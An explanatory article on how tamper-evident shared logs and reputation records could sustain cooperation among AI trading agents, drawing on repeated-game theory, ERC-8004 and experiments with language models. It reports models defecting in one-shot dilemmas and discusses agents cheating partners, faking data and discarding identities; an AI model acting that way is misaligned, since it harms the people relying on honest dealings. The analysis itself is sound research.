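# Tamper-evident shared logs and inspectable histories as a basis for cooperation among AI agents

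## The cooperation problem and the kinds of record that bear on it

AI agents are programs, most of which now run on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or firm with little supervision. Some tasks involve buying from or working for other agents, which often belong to strangers. One proposal for making such dealings safer is a shared log, a record of agents' actions that many parties can read and add to but not edit. An agent would check the log to see how an unfamiliar agent has treated others before dealing with it. If the log is also tamper-evident, meaning that anyone can detect when an entry is later changed or removed, past bad behavior is harder to hide.

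In announcing a service through which AI agents can pay one another, Mastercard (2026) described an agent that manages a delivery and pays for freight, a loading bay reservation and temporary cold-chain monitoring data (readings of whether the goods have stayed cold). Suppose the seller of those readings is an agent the buyer has never dealt with and will probably never deal with again. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement, which addresses the seller's risk of not getting paid. But the buyer must pay before it can tell whether the readings are real, and inventing readings is much cheaper for the seller than collecting them. Nobody will go to court over a fraction of a cent.

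### Why defection wins a single encounter

Game theorists reduce cases like this to the donation game. A donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Paying the cost is cooperation, and keeping the money is defection. Say that honest work costs an agent 1 and is worth 3 to its partner. If both agents are donor and recipient at once, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice, an agent's payoffs are these:

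| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 3 | 0 |

An agent gains exactly c by defecting, whatever its partner does. Both agents can work this out, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Any game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. The donation game is a special case because the gain from defecting is the same against a cooperator as against a defector. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, call this a knife-edge case. The two gains differ in other prisoner's dilemmas, and the paper shows that this difference determines whether the simplest records can support cooperation robustly.

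Language models tend to defect, as the arithmetic predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models into four one-off dilemmas of this sort and told each to maximise its own points. The models defected most of the time, and often every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its decisions in three of the games. The instruction surely pushed the models towards defection, but an owner who sends an agent out to trade may well give it a similar one.

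### Direct and indirect reciprocity

If the same two agents will meet again, each can answer a refusal to cooperate with a refusal of its own. Cooperation that rests on this ability to respond in kind is called direct reciprocity. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. One can also read δ as the probability that there is a next round, because the expected total payoff is the same. If that probability is 0.8 after every round, the agents will play an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds in all.

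Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, and after each round the two meet again with probability δ. If the agent always cooperates, it earns b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). If it defects, it earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough.

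If two agents both follow this strategy and δ is above the threshold, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The folk theorem extends this result to many games and outcomes. If players are patient enough and can see what everyone does, almost any outcome that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it can be an equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the same repeated game, and the theorem does not determine whether a group will end up cooperating or defecting.

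*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) points out that in the simple version of this argument, where everyone sees every action, the patience that cooperation requires does not grow with the size of the group. The theorem does not apply to large groups in practice because nobody in them sees every action. A shared log is, in effect, an attempt to make those actions visible to everyone.

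That matters for the logistics agent because it will not return, so direct reciprocity gives it no protection against a seller who cheats. It has to rely on indirect reciprocity, in which third parties treat an agent according to how it treated others. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) contrasts the direct form, "I help you and you help me", with the indirect form, "I help you and somebody else helps me".

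A short calculation shows how much third parties must know about an agent's past for helping to be its better choice. Suppose every agent helps unless it knows its partner to be a defector, and let q be the chance that it can look the partner up. A helper among such agents earns b − c per encounter. A lone defector collects b only from partners who could not look it up, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. Helping earns more when q > c/b. Direct reciprocity has the same threshold, except that there q is the chance of meeting again. With the numbers above, a log that covers a little over a third of encounters would be enough.

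However, the calculation depends on the assumptions that agents refuse to cooperate with known defectors and that others do not hold a refusal against the agent that refused. Whether others hold it against that agent depends on what they can see.

### Logs, records and reputation scores

The log, the record and the reputation score are different things, and a designer can get one right and another wrong. The log is the whole store of entries. A record is what an agent's current partner can see of that agent's past, which may be much less than the log holds. A reputation score is a number computed from the record.

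*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for agent commerce, lets agents find and assess one another without prior trust on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no one of them can quietly rewrite it). A fuller draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, lets a client post a score from 0 to 100 for an agent that has worked for it, and later revoke the score. The ledger keeps both the score and the revocation. However, a partner who asks for an agent's feedback gets a list without the revoked scores unless it requests them, and a partner who asks for a summary gets only a count and an average. Partners who read the full record, the default list or the summary may therefore form different opinions of the same agent.

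Scores lose information that matters for reciprocity, such as the order of an agent's actions. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, shows a model a stranger's recent actions and a score that adds 1 for each cooperation and subtracts 1 for each defection. An agent that cooperated three times and then defected twice scores +1, as does one that defected twice and then cooperated three times. Most people would rather deal with the second agent, which has been cooperating recently, but they couldn't identify it from the score alone.

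### First-order records, second-order records and full histories

Even an unsummarised record can leave out information a partner needs. Suppose agent B once refused to help agent C, and agent A later refused to help B. A's new partner looks up A's past and has to decide how to interpret A's refusal.

A first-order record shows only A's own actions, so the new partner learns that A refused to help somebody but not whether A was punishing a cheat or is a cheat itself. Wolitzky describes this as the inability to tell "justified" defections from "unjustified" ones. If a refusal always counts against the agent who refuses, agents have a reason to keep helping cheats, and cheating goes unpunished.

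A second-order record also shows how past partners acted towards A, so the new partner can see what B did in the encounter where A refused it. If B refused too, A looks no worse than B. If B cooperated, perhaps hoping to make amends, A looks like an exploiter of a willing partner. A's second-order record does not contain the fact that would excuse A, B's earlier refusal of C, because A had no part in that encounter.

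With a full history, the new partner can follow A's record to B's, find that B refused C, and then check C's record. This last step can reverse the verdict on A, depending on the assessment rule, which turns recorded actions into a verdict such as good or bad. The verdict an agent currently carries is its standing. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) studies a rule under which refusing a bad agent earns a good reputation and refusing a good agent earns a bad one. Under this rule, if C was good, B's refusal made B bad, and A was right to refuse B. If C was a known cheat, B was right to refuse C, so B was good and A was wrong to refuse B. A's standing therefore depends on C's conduct, even though A may never have heard of C.

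C's standing depends in the same way on C's partners, whose standing depends on their own partners, and so on. Clark and colleagues consider this a serious objection to theories based on standing, since most societies are unlikely to have information that goes back so far. The objection is weaker for software agents that share a log, because they can follow a chain of entries with a few lookups if the entries exist. They may still not make good use of so much history.

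Some records, such as a full history, depend on the partner's own record. Wolitzky calls these records "interdependent", while Tewolde and colleagues use the term "higher-order information".

### Four properties inside "a perfect record"

A system can have integrity, completeness, lasting identity or agreement on how to judge without having the other three, but discussions of a perfect record usually treat them as one property.

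Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since its author wrote it. Engineers know how to provide this, for instance with hash chains, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. An entry can have integrity even if its author lied.

Completeness means that every relevant action got into the log. Ethereum's draft does well on integrity, since nobody can delete the pointers and fingerprints on the ledger. It does much worse on completeness, because clients need not leave feedback and can do so only with the agent's signed permission, which an agent planning to cheat has good reason to withhold. eBay had a related problem when buyers and sellers could rate each other, because a cheated buyer who left a bad rating risked getting one in return. Wolitzky reports strong evidence that sellers retaliated in this way in 2006 and 2007. In 2008 eBay changed its system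 so that only sellers receive ratings.

Lasting identity means that an agent and its name stay together. An agent that can drop a bad name and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing, never has to keep a reputation worse than a newcomer's. Friedman and Resnick, whose result Wolitzky summarises, showed that when players also make occasional mistakes, whitewashing limits how well a community can do, however patient its members are. Roughly, the best it can do is make newcomers cooperate with established members who sometimes defect on them. Names can also change hands. Under Ethereum's draft, an agent's identity is a token that its owner may transfer, so a buyer could in principle acquire a clean record with it.

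Agreement on how to judge means that readers of the same entries reach the same verdict. *ERC-8004* leaves most of the scoring to whoever wants to do it. It is doubtful that language models would agree on their own. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a bare description of a three-player game, including the players' reputations, and asked them to approve or disapprove of each action. Both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection in almost every context. If A refused B after B had refused C, a model judging this way would call A bad, while an agent that followed stern-judging and knew C to be good would call A good. The two would then treat A in opposite ways, and each could cite an authentic and complete log in its support.

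### What a perfect record would achieve

A log with all four properties might make cooperation certain, since no cheating could go unnoticed. It might instead turn indirect reciprocity into direct reciprocity, with the whole population acting like a single partner who remembers everything. Its effect might also be weaker than either of these, or different in kind.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full histories can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, just as repeated play with one partner can. In their experiments, however, language models did much better with the same partner than with changing partners whose histories they could see. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from everyone defecting and 1 the payoff from everyone cooperating, the models averaged 0.59 when they kept the same partner. With changing partners, they averaged 0.32 when they could see each partner's recent rounds and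 0.23 when they could also see rounds played by the partner's past partners. The difference between the last two averages is small relative to the spread in the results, and the models saw only three rounds back, but there was no sign that the richer record helped.

Anyone who wants to build a shared log for agents therefore needs to know what a complete public record could secure at best, and then has to make a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

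1. what each entry must record, from the bare action up to links that let a reader trace a full history;
2. how to make the log tamper-evident, and how to get every relevant action into it;
3. who judges the recorded actions, and by which assessment rule;
4. how to allow for errors, and how long an old entry should count;
5. how to treat an agent that shows only part of its history;
6. how to detect fabricated entries and identities that their owners can throw away;
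7. how an agent can prove that its record is good without revealing the record;
8. how to keep sellers from using the same log to hold up prices.

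## What a complete public record can and cannot secure

Suppose a shared log accurately records every action under names that agents cannot drop or sell. The only open question is then how readers judge the entries. In each round, the agents meet in random pairs and play the donation game, each acting as both donor and recipient. Every agent cooperates with partners that have never cheated and permanently refuses to cooperate with those that have. Cheating means defecting against a partner in good standing, so refusing to cooperate with a cheat does not count.

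### The condition for cooperation, with and without the record

An agent that cheats once saves c in that round. From the next round on, every partner refuses it, and it loses the b − c that it would otherwise have earned each time. The next round's loss has weight δ, the one after that δ², and so on, and these weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay as long as

c ≤ (b − c)δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c − cδ ≤ bδ − cδ. The cδ terms cancel, leaving δ ≥ c/b. This is the same threshold as for two agents who meet repeatedly, and it holds for any population size.

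Now take the log away and let each agent remember only what its own partners did to it. After an act of cheating, only the victim refuses the cheat. In a population of N, the cheat meets that victim in one encounter out of N − 1 on average, so the future loss shrinks to

(b − c)δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.95, an agent expects 20 encounters in all and gains 1 by cheating. Under a public record, the full future loss from cheating is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38, which is easily enough to deter it. With pairwise memory in a population of 101, the loss is only a hundredth of that, 0.38, which is too little. Pairwise memory is enough only while 38/(N − 1) is at least 1, so only in populations of up to 39.

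An agent's expected number of encounters is 1/(1 − δ). Under the pairwise condition, this number must be at least 1 + (N − 1)c/(b − c) for honesty to be in the agent's interest.

| Population | Encounters needed, pairwise memory | Encounters needed, public record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 39 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 51 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 1.5 |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 1.5 |

### What strangers can do without a record

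The table slightly understates how well agents can cooperate without a log, because they have a cruder defence than pairwise memory. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. Every agent cooperates until someone defects against it, and from then on it defects against everybody. Defection spreads through the community and eventually reaches the agent that started it.

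In a population of 100 agents with the same payoffs and δ, the cheat and its victim are the first two defectors. On average over the random pairings, about 4 agents are defecting after the next round, then 8, 15, 28 and 49, and nearly all are defecting eight rounds after the first offence. The cheat does well at first because most of its partners still cooperate, but overall it ends up about 24 worse off than if it had stayed honest. Under the public record it would end up 37 worse off, the loss of 38 minus the gain of 1.

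Contagion is therefore a serious deterrent, but it leaves all 100 agents earning nothing. With the public record, the only agents who lose are the cheat and, each round, the one agent matched with it. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Kandori's own remark that under contagion "innocent players will necessarily be punished" and that a little noise destroys cooperation altogether.

A cheated agent also may not pass the defection on. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) explains that an agent whose partner defects in the first round should conclude that probably only one agent has started defecting. If it keeps cooperating, it slows the contagion, which benefits a patient agent, so the threat to spread defection may not be credible. Kandori proved that the threat is credible when the loss from cooperating with a defector is large relative to the gain from defecting on a cooperator. The required loss becomes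 implausibly large as the population grows, and in the donation game the loss can never exceed the gain, since both equal c.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. After every round, all agents see the same random number, which with some probability signals an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. Ellison sets that probability so that an agent who has seen no defection is exactly indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion. An agent who has seen a defection then strictly prefers to defect, because some of the partners it would infect will catch the defection from someone else anyway, so cooperating does less to slow the spread. Sufficiently patient agents can then sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Ellison also showed how to do without the random number, by splitting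 the rounds into several interleaved games so that a defection in one does not affect the others.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, seem to contradict this. Their Proposition 3.3 concerns an endless donation game in which only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. They prove that universal defection is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which each agent's plan is still its best choice after any history. The two results differ because Zhu and colleagues assume that no pair ever meets twice and that agents who were not present act only on public information. The second assumption rules out contagion, which depends on agents acting on private bad experiences. The first requires an endless supply of agents, since the game never ends. The proposition is right about its own game, but it doesn't show that a fixed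 community without a log must fail.

Broken or malicious agents provide a better argument for the log. Ellison's contagion still works when agents make occasional independent mistakes, but not when some agents always defect, as some in a large population of AI agents surely will. Wolitzky presents a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, about populations where agents cannot recognise one another and each has a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector. As the population grows, the average payoff in every equilibrium falls towards that of universal defection, however patient the agents are. This happens because one more permanent defector hardly changes what everybody experiences in a large population, so a normal agent could imitate one almost unnoticed. It would do so unless it was already defecting nearly all the time.

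Recognising partners doesn't sustain cooperation if each pair meets too rarely for pairwise punishment to work. Wolitzky's intuition is that an agent learns only one bit per round, whether its current partner cooperated, but needs on the order of N bits to keep track of N agents. By the time it has collected them, the rewards and punishments are too far off to matter. Showing every agent a few extra facts per round, such as the latest actions of ten random agents, doesn't solve this problem if the number of facts stays fixed while the population grows.

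Wolitzky notes that the theorem does not cover a signal about the partner an agent is about to meet, and that such a signal can sometimes support cooperation even in an infinite population. A shared log provides more or less this signal. Under the rule at the start of this section, agents look up their next partner and refuse known cheats, so permanent defectors do limited damage. If a tenth of the population always defects, an honest agent has a tenth fewer good encounters to lose, and the deterrent drops from 38 to 34.2.

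The lookup doesn't need to return the whole history. Kandori's second main result is that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome when each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and someone updates the labels systematically. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) proved a similar theorem in *Social Norms and Random Matching Games*. Dal Bó (2007) compares the two in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*. Both assume two groups, with members of one always meeting members of the other and everyone in a group earning the same. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite use a weaker notion of equilibrium, which doesn't require punishing to be worthwhile after every history. Kandori's theorem does require this, but it restricts the game. Dal Bó proves a result that meets Kandori's requirement for all symmetric games by letting the rule punish bystanders as well as offenders.

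These theorems mean that an agent can act on a one-word verdict and still get everything a full public history could support. However, they assume that the verdict is correct and that everybody uses the same one.

### Why cooperation is still not guaranteed

Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation is an equilibrium if every action is public and the discount factor is at least c/b (Proposition 3.4). In their version the two roles alternate, so a cooperating agent loses c now, gains b next round, loses c again, and so on. With a discount factor γ, this stream is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), or about 19 with the usual numbers. In their proof, every agent defects forever once anyone defects anywhere, so a defector gets nothing.

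Even with a public record, universal defection remains a second equilibrium, as it does in the game between two partners who interact repeatedly. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, find that always defecting is an equilibrium for all parameter values in their model. No improvement to the log removes this equilibrium, in which the log would accurately show that everyone defects.

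When records are public, a small share of cooperators can make it worthwhile to abandon universal defection. Suppose all records start blank, a share z of the other agents follow the rule from the start of this section, and the rest always defect. An agent that joins the rule-followers gives up 1 by helping its first partner, whose record is still blank. Every permanent defector has a bad entry after the first round, so from then on the agent cooperates only with other rule-followers and gains 2 each time it meets one. Its expected future gain is 38z, so joining is worthwhile when z is at least 1/38, or about 2.6%, which means three out of a hundred other agents. With pairwise memory, the same calculation requires z to be above 2.6, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

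With a shared log, a few firms that agreed on a rule and deployed their agents together could make cooperation worthwhile for everyone else. This is a big practical advantage, probably bigger than the lower threshold. But the calculation assumes that these firms have already agreed and that they all read the entries in the same way. Wolitzky calls this gap the "missing choreographer" problem, a phrase from the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis. Repeated-game theory assumes that players coordinate on some equilibrium but does little to explain how. Wolitzky knows of no work on whether coordination gets harder as the group in a repeated game grows.

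A complete public record can also support outcomes other than universal cooperation and universal defection. Dal Bó proves that the folk theorem also holds for randomly matched agents when everyone sees everything, and some of the outcomes it allows are ugly. In one example, four players are matched at random to play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 3. One player, the "king", always defects. The other three, the "serfs", always cooperate, even with the king, and if anyone deviates, everyone defects forever.

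A serf loses 3 when it meets the king and earns 2 with each of the other serfs, so it averages a third of a point per round. That is enough to keep it complying if δ is at least 0.9. The king gets 4 every round. In a lasting relationship with a single serf, the king could never average more than 2.8, because beyond that the serf would do better to leave. The public record makes the exploitation possible, since a serf that refuses the king loses the cooperation of the other serfs.

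In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the arrangement is easier to sustain in a larger group. Among 101 agents, each serf meets the king once in a hundred encounters, averages a payoff of 1.97 per encounter, and will comply if δ is at least 0.34, slightly above the one-third needed for ordinary cooperation. A dominant platform would be an example of this arrangement if its agents never delivered but other agents' records suffered for refusing to serve them. The log would still be accurate and complete, and agents would be following the rule.

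A known end date also undoes cooperation, even when every action is public (Zhu and colleagues, Proposition 3.2). If everyone knows the log will close after round 100, every agent defects in that round because nobody will read the entry later. Nothing an agent does in round 99 can then change how its round-100 partner behaves, so every agent defects in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It doesn't apply if each round is followed by another with probability 0.95, because the agents never know that a round is the last.

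Operators can usually avoid announcing a closing date for the log, but an individual agent may still have an end date. If the owner plans to replace an agent on Friday, a bad entry from its last deal has no consequences for that agent, although it would matter to the owner if the replacement inherited the name. For the log to deter misconduct, someone who cares about future deals must be accountable for each entry.

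### How close this comes to direct reciprocity

Because the thresholds match, it is tempting to conclude that a public record just gives indirect reciprocity the force of direct reciprocity. As far as the cheat's own incentives go, this is correct. Schmid and colleagues make the comparison exact, although they measure time differently. Their δ is the probability that two agents who have just met will meet each other again. Direct reciprocity needs this to be at least c/b. Indirect reciprocity in a population of n needs it to be at least

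c/(b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)),

where ε is the chance that an onlooker mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse.

In the example with 101 agents and 20 expected encounters each, two agents who have just met will meet again with probability 0.16. Direct reciprocity fails because it requires a probability of 0.33. With exact observation, indirect reciprocity requires only 1/201, or about 0.005. This is the public-record threshold from above, converted from a one-third chance of meeting anybody again to the chance of meeting the same partner again. The log loses its advantage if onlookers get more than a third of actions wrong, because with these payoffs the threshold for indirect reciprocity is then higher than the one for direct reciprocity.

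Schmid and colleagues also show that when errors are rare and neither kind of reciprocity can sustain cooperation, no other strategy can either, even if it uses unlimited past information. So a richer record cannot lower the threshold below c/b, though it might make cooperation easier to start or maintain.

The simulations favour direct reciprocity as a way to start cooperation more than the thresholds do. Schmid and colleagues let simulated players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Indirect reciprocity produced more cooperation when players interacted only a few times. Direct reciprocity produced more when they interacted many times, even with no observation errors, because populations of defectors were harder to break into under indirect reciprocity. This result doesn't carry over directly to the 2.6% figure above, which depends on a rule that excuses players for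 refusing to cooperate with defectors. The simulated players judged each other by actions alone, so such refusals spoiled the refuser's own reputation.

Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, add a third way of responding, in which an agent treats its next partner as its last partner treated it. This generalized reciprocity needs no log, and agents don't have to remember who their partners were. Its threshold for the chance of meeting the same partner again is also c/b. The three modes differ in how much forgiveness they allow, measured by the share of defections that agents can overlook before cheating becomes advantageous. With 101 agents, b = 3, c = 1, a 0.8 chance of meeting again and no errors, the paper's formulas give 58% for direct reciprocity, 67% for indirect reciprocity and under 2% for generalized reciprocity. The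 last figure is so low because an agent that responds to a defection by defecting against its next partner barely punishes the original defector.

In simulations by Pal and colleagues, only indirect reciprocity led to cooperation when pairs had a 0.5 chance of meeting again. At 0.99, direct reciprocity overtook indirect reciprocity. Generalized reciprocity led to defection at both probabilities. The researchers stress that individuals will not necessarily learn a cooperative equilibrium just because one exists.

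Some existence proofs have a related weakness, because the equilibrium leaves agents indifferent between cooperating and cheating. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) proves that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma, under either kind of reciprocity or any mixture of them. The proof uses equalizer strategies, which fix a partner's payoff at the same level whatever the partner does. If everyone else plays one, an agent gains nothing by cheating, but it also gains nothing by cooperating or by punishing cheats. Indifferent agents might drift away from the rule, especially if looking up a partner's record lowers their payoff.

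A public record differs most from direct reciprocity in who has a reason to punish. When two agents deal only with each other, the victim does the punishing, and refusing to cooperate is its best reply because it expects the cheat to defect again. With a public record, the punishers are strangers that the cheat never harmed. Refusing raises a stranger's immediate payoff by 1, but the log also records the refusal, so whether punishing benefits the stranger overall depends on how later partners count it.

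In explaining Proposition 3.4, Zhu and colleagues suggest a rule that donors cooperate only with recipients who have never defected. Taken literally, this rule fails to deter cheating. If a donor with a clean record refuses to help a known cheat, it has now defected, and nobody will ever help it again. If it helps, it keeps its clean record, and future exchanges leave it about 19 ahead even after what it gives up to help the cheat. Every donor would therefore help the cheat, and cheating would go unpunished. The formal proof avoids this problem because there everyone stops cooperating with everyone after a defection, so a donor loses nothing by refusing. But this means a single faulty agent can end cooperation for the whole population, even with a perfect log.

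The rule at the start of this section avoids both problems by excusing refusals of known cheats. Dal Bó describes another rule, which rewards the punisher. For a set number of rounds, the offender must cooperate while its partners defect on it. In the donation game, each partner then earns b = 3 instead of the usual 2, so strangers gain by carrying out the punishment.

One round of this penance is enough. The cheat saves c when it cheats, but in the next round it gives up c and receives nothing, which leaves it b worse off than normal. Cheating brings no net gain if c ≤ δb, which is again δ ≥ c/b. An agent that skips its penance saves c and owes the same penance a round later, so the same condition deters skipping. Permanent punishment is therefore unnecessary under ideal conditions. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.95, the discounted loss from one round of penance is 2.85, against a gain of 1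 from cheating. The loss under permanent punishment is 38, and the smaller margin could matter if some acts of cheating are missing from the log.

Both solutions require later partners to recognise that a particular defection was allowed, which a first-order record does not tell them.

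## Deciding what each entry must record

An entry can hold only an agent's own action, or it can add context, such as what the partner did and how good the partner's record was at the time. Rating systems differ in how much of this context they provide. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) point out in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that eBay users learn nothing about how a partner's past partners behaved. Airbnb users can look up the feedback a partner left about others.

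### Justified defection

Suppose agents A and X have each had three encounters. In the second, A refused to cooperate with a known cheat, who also defected, while X cheated an honest partner. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| | A, which refused a cheat | X, which cheated |
|---|---|---|
| First-order record | C, D, C | C, D, C |
| Second-order record (own action, then partner's) | CC, DD, CC | CC, DC, CC |

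Later partners who see only first-order records must treat A, who refused to help a cheat, the same as X, the cheat. If they forgive both, X loses nothing by cheating. If they refuse both, A would have done better to help X. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.95, A saved 1 by refusing and lost future cooperation worth 38.

### Why image scoring gives no strict reason to discriminate

The best-known rule for first-order records is image scoring, from Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Every agent starts with a score of 0, gains a point when it helps and loses one when it refuses. Each agent's strategy is a number k, and it helps anyone whose score is at least k. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.1, each with an average of 2.5 interactions per generation. Agents left offspring in proportion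 to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every agent used k = 0, so they all helped anyone without a negative score.

That cooperation did not last once offspring occasionally mutated. When everyone helps, discriminating and indiscriminate helpers earn the same, so indiscriminate helpers can spread by chance. Defectors then exploit them, discriminating helpers beat the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

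The underlying weakness is that an agent's future treatment depends only on its own score. Helping reduces its payoff by c and raises its score by one point, whoever the recipient is, so helping a low scorer is as worthwhile as helping a high scorer. An agent can be indifferent between helping and refusing, but it can never strictly prefer to help high scorers and refuse low scorers.

In the simplest version, partners look only at an agent's last action. If they always refused to help an agent that had just defected, it would save 1 by defecting but lose 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 in the next round, so it would help everyone, even defectors. If they refused about 35% of the time, the expected loss would equal the 1 it saved. Discriminating between cooperators and defectors would then be a best reply, but so would every other strategy. Generous Scoring, the first-order equilibrium that Schmid and colleagues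 construct, makes agents indifferent in this way.

### Standing rules and the information they need

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot support cooperation when agents make errors, whereas a rule based on standing can. The difference is that a standing rule takes account of whom the agent refused. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) compares four common rules, which give a donor these verdicts:

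| Rule | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner saves c and keeps its good standing, so it has a strict reason to discriminate. Shunning also gives it a strict reason to refuse, but only because it loses its good standing whether or not it helps. Bad standing therefore spreads to any agent that meets a bad one.

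Schmid and colleagues describe how Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched every rule that assigns good or bad standing from the donor's action, the recipient's standing and the donor's own standing. No rule based on the action alone sustained cooperation, but eight others did, and these are known as the leading eight. They agree on five cases: helping a good agent earns good standing and refusing one earns bad standing, whatever the donor's own standing, and a good agent that refuses a bad one stays good. They differ in the other three cases (a good agent helps a bad one, a bad agent helps a bad one, a bad agent refuses a bad one). Each of these can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the donor's own standing.

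People seem to judge similarly. In the three-level reputation experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), defection usually lowered a donor's reputation by one level, but defection against a bad recipient left the donor's reputation unchanged.

A reader who applies a standing rule needs to know the recipient's standing, but biologists and economists use the term "second-order" differently. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) follows the usual practice in biology and calls the recipient's past helpfulness "second-order information". A second-order record, as economists define it, contains less information than that, so the reader needs a full history or a stored verdict to find the partner's standing.

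### How far second-order records go

The poorer record is enough in many cases. Clark and colleagues model a very large population whose members meet at random. Each agent survives to the next round with a fixed probability, and newcomers with blank records replace those that leave. Nobody knows when the game began. Partners see only each other's records, and the log occasionally records an action incorrectly. Clark and colleagues consider only strict equilibria, in which an agent does worse by departing from its strategy. This excludes equilibria that depend on agents being indifferent between actions. Their positive results apply in the limit where agents live long and errors are rare.

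They prove that with second-order records, nearly everyone can cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma. Two agents in good standing cooperate with each other. If either is in bad standing, both defect. An agent loses its good standing when an entry shows anything other than both cooperating (CC) or both defecting (DD). This works because a cheat also defects while being punished. The resulting DD entry shows that the other agent had a reason to defect, so nobody needs to look up the cheat's past.

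Taken literally, the rule also penalises victims, because an honest agent whose partner unexpectedly cheats gets a CD entry and loses its standing. In the donation game, a designer can avoid this by penalising only DC. Agents still have no reason to help cheats, since helping costs c and earns nothing.

### When first-order records fail

With first-order records, the only strict equilibrium of the donation game is for everyone to always defect. The proof extends the argument about image scoring. Whoever the partner is, defecting saves c and has the same effect on the agent's record. An agent with a given record must therefore cooperate with everybody or defect against everybody. But then no agent's treatment depends on its record, so nobody has a reason to keep a clean one.

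Cooperation becomes possible if an agent gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. Economists call such a game supermodular. A clean record can then be worth more to an agent than the gain it gives up by cooperating with a cooperator, but less than the larger gain it gives up by cooperating with a defector.

We can compare games by setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and dividing all payoffs by the payoff for mutual cooperation. Then g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The second game below is a joint job in which an honest agent spends an extra 1 redoing its half if its partner's half is fake. The third is a deal with a large deposit that a cheat can take.

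| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against cooperator | Cooperate with defector | Both defect | g | l | Cooperation with first-order records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Joint job | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | up to full |
| Deposit deal | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | none |

The donation game fails because g is not below l. The joint job passes because g is below both l and 1. If g is 1 or more, l must exceed g + g², which is 3.75 for the deposit deal. For supermodular games, Clark and colleagues also require that the log contain some errors and that two partners never settle for an outcome when another self-enforcing one would be better for both.

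Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) explain the limit on g in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II*. To deter defection, each bad entry must lose its owner at least g cooperative encounters. In each of those encounters the partner also defects and gets a bad entry. In the deposit deal, each bad entry therefore leads to at least 1.5 more, so a single mistake makes cooperation collapse. In the joint job, each bad entry can lead to as few as 0.5 more, and the chain then ends after an average of two bad entries, counting the first.

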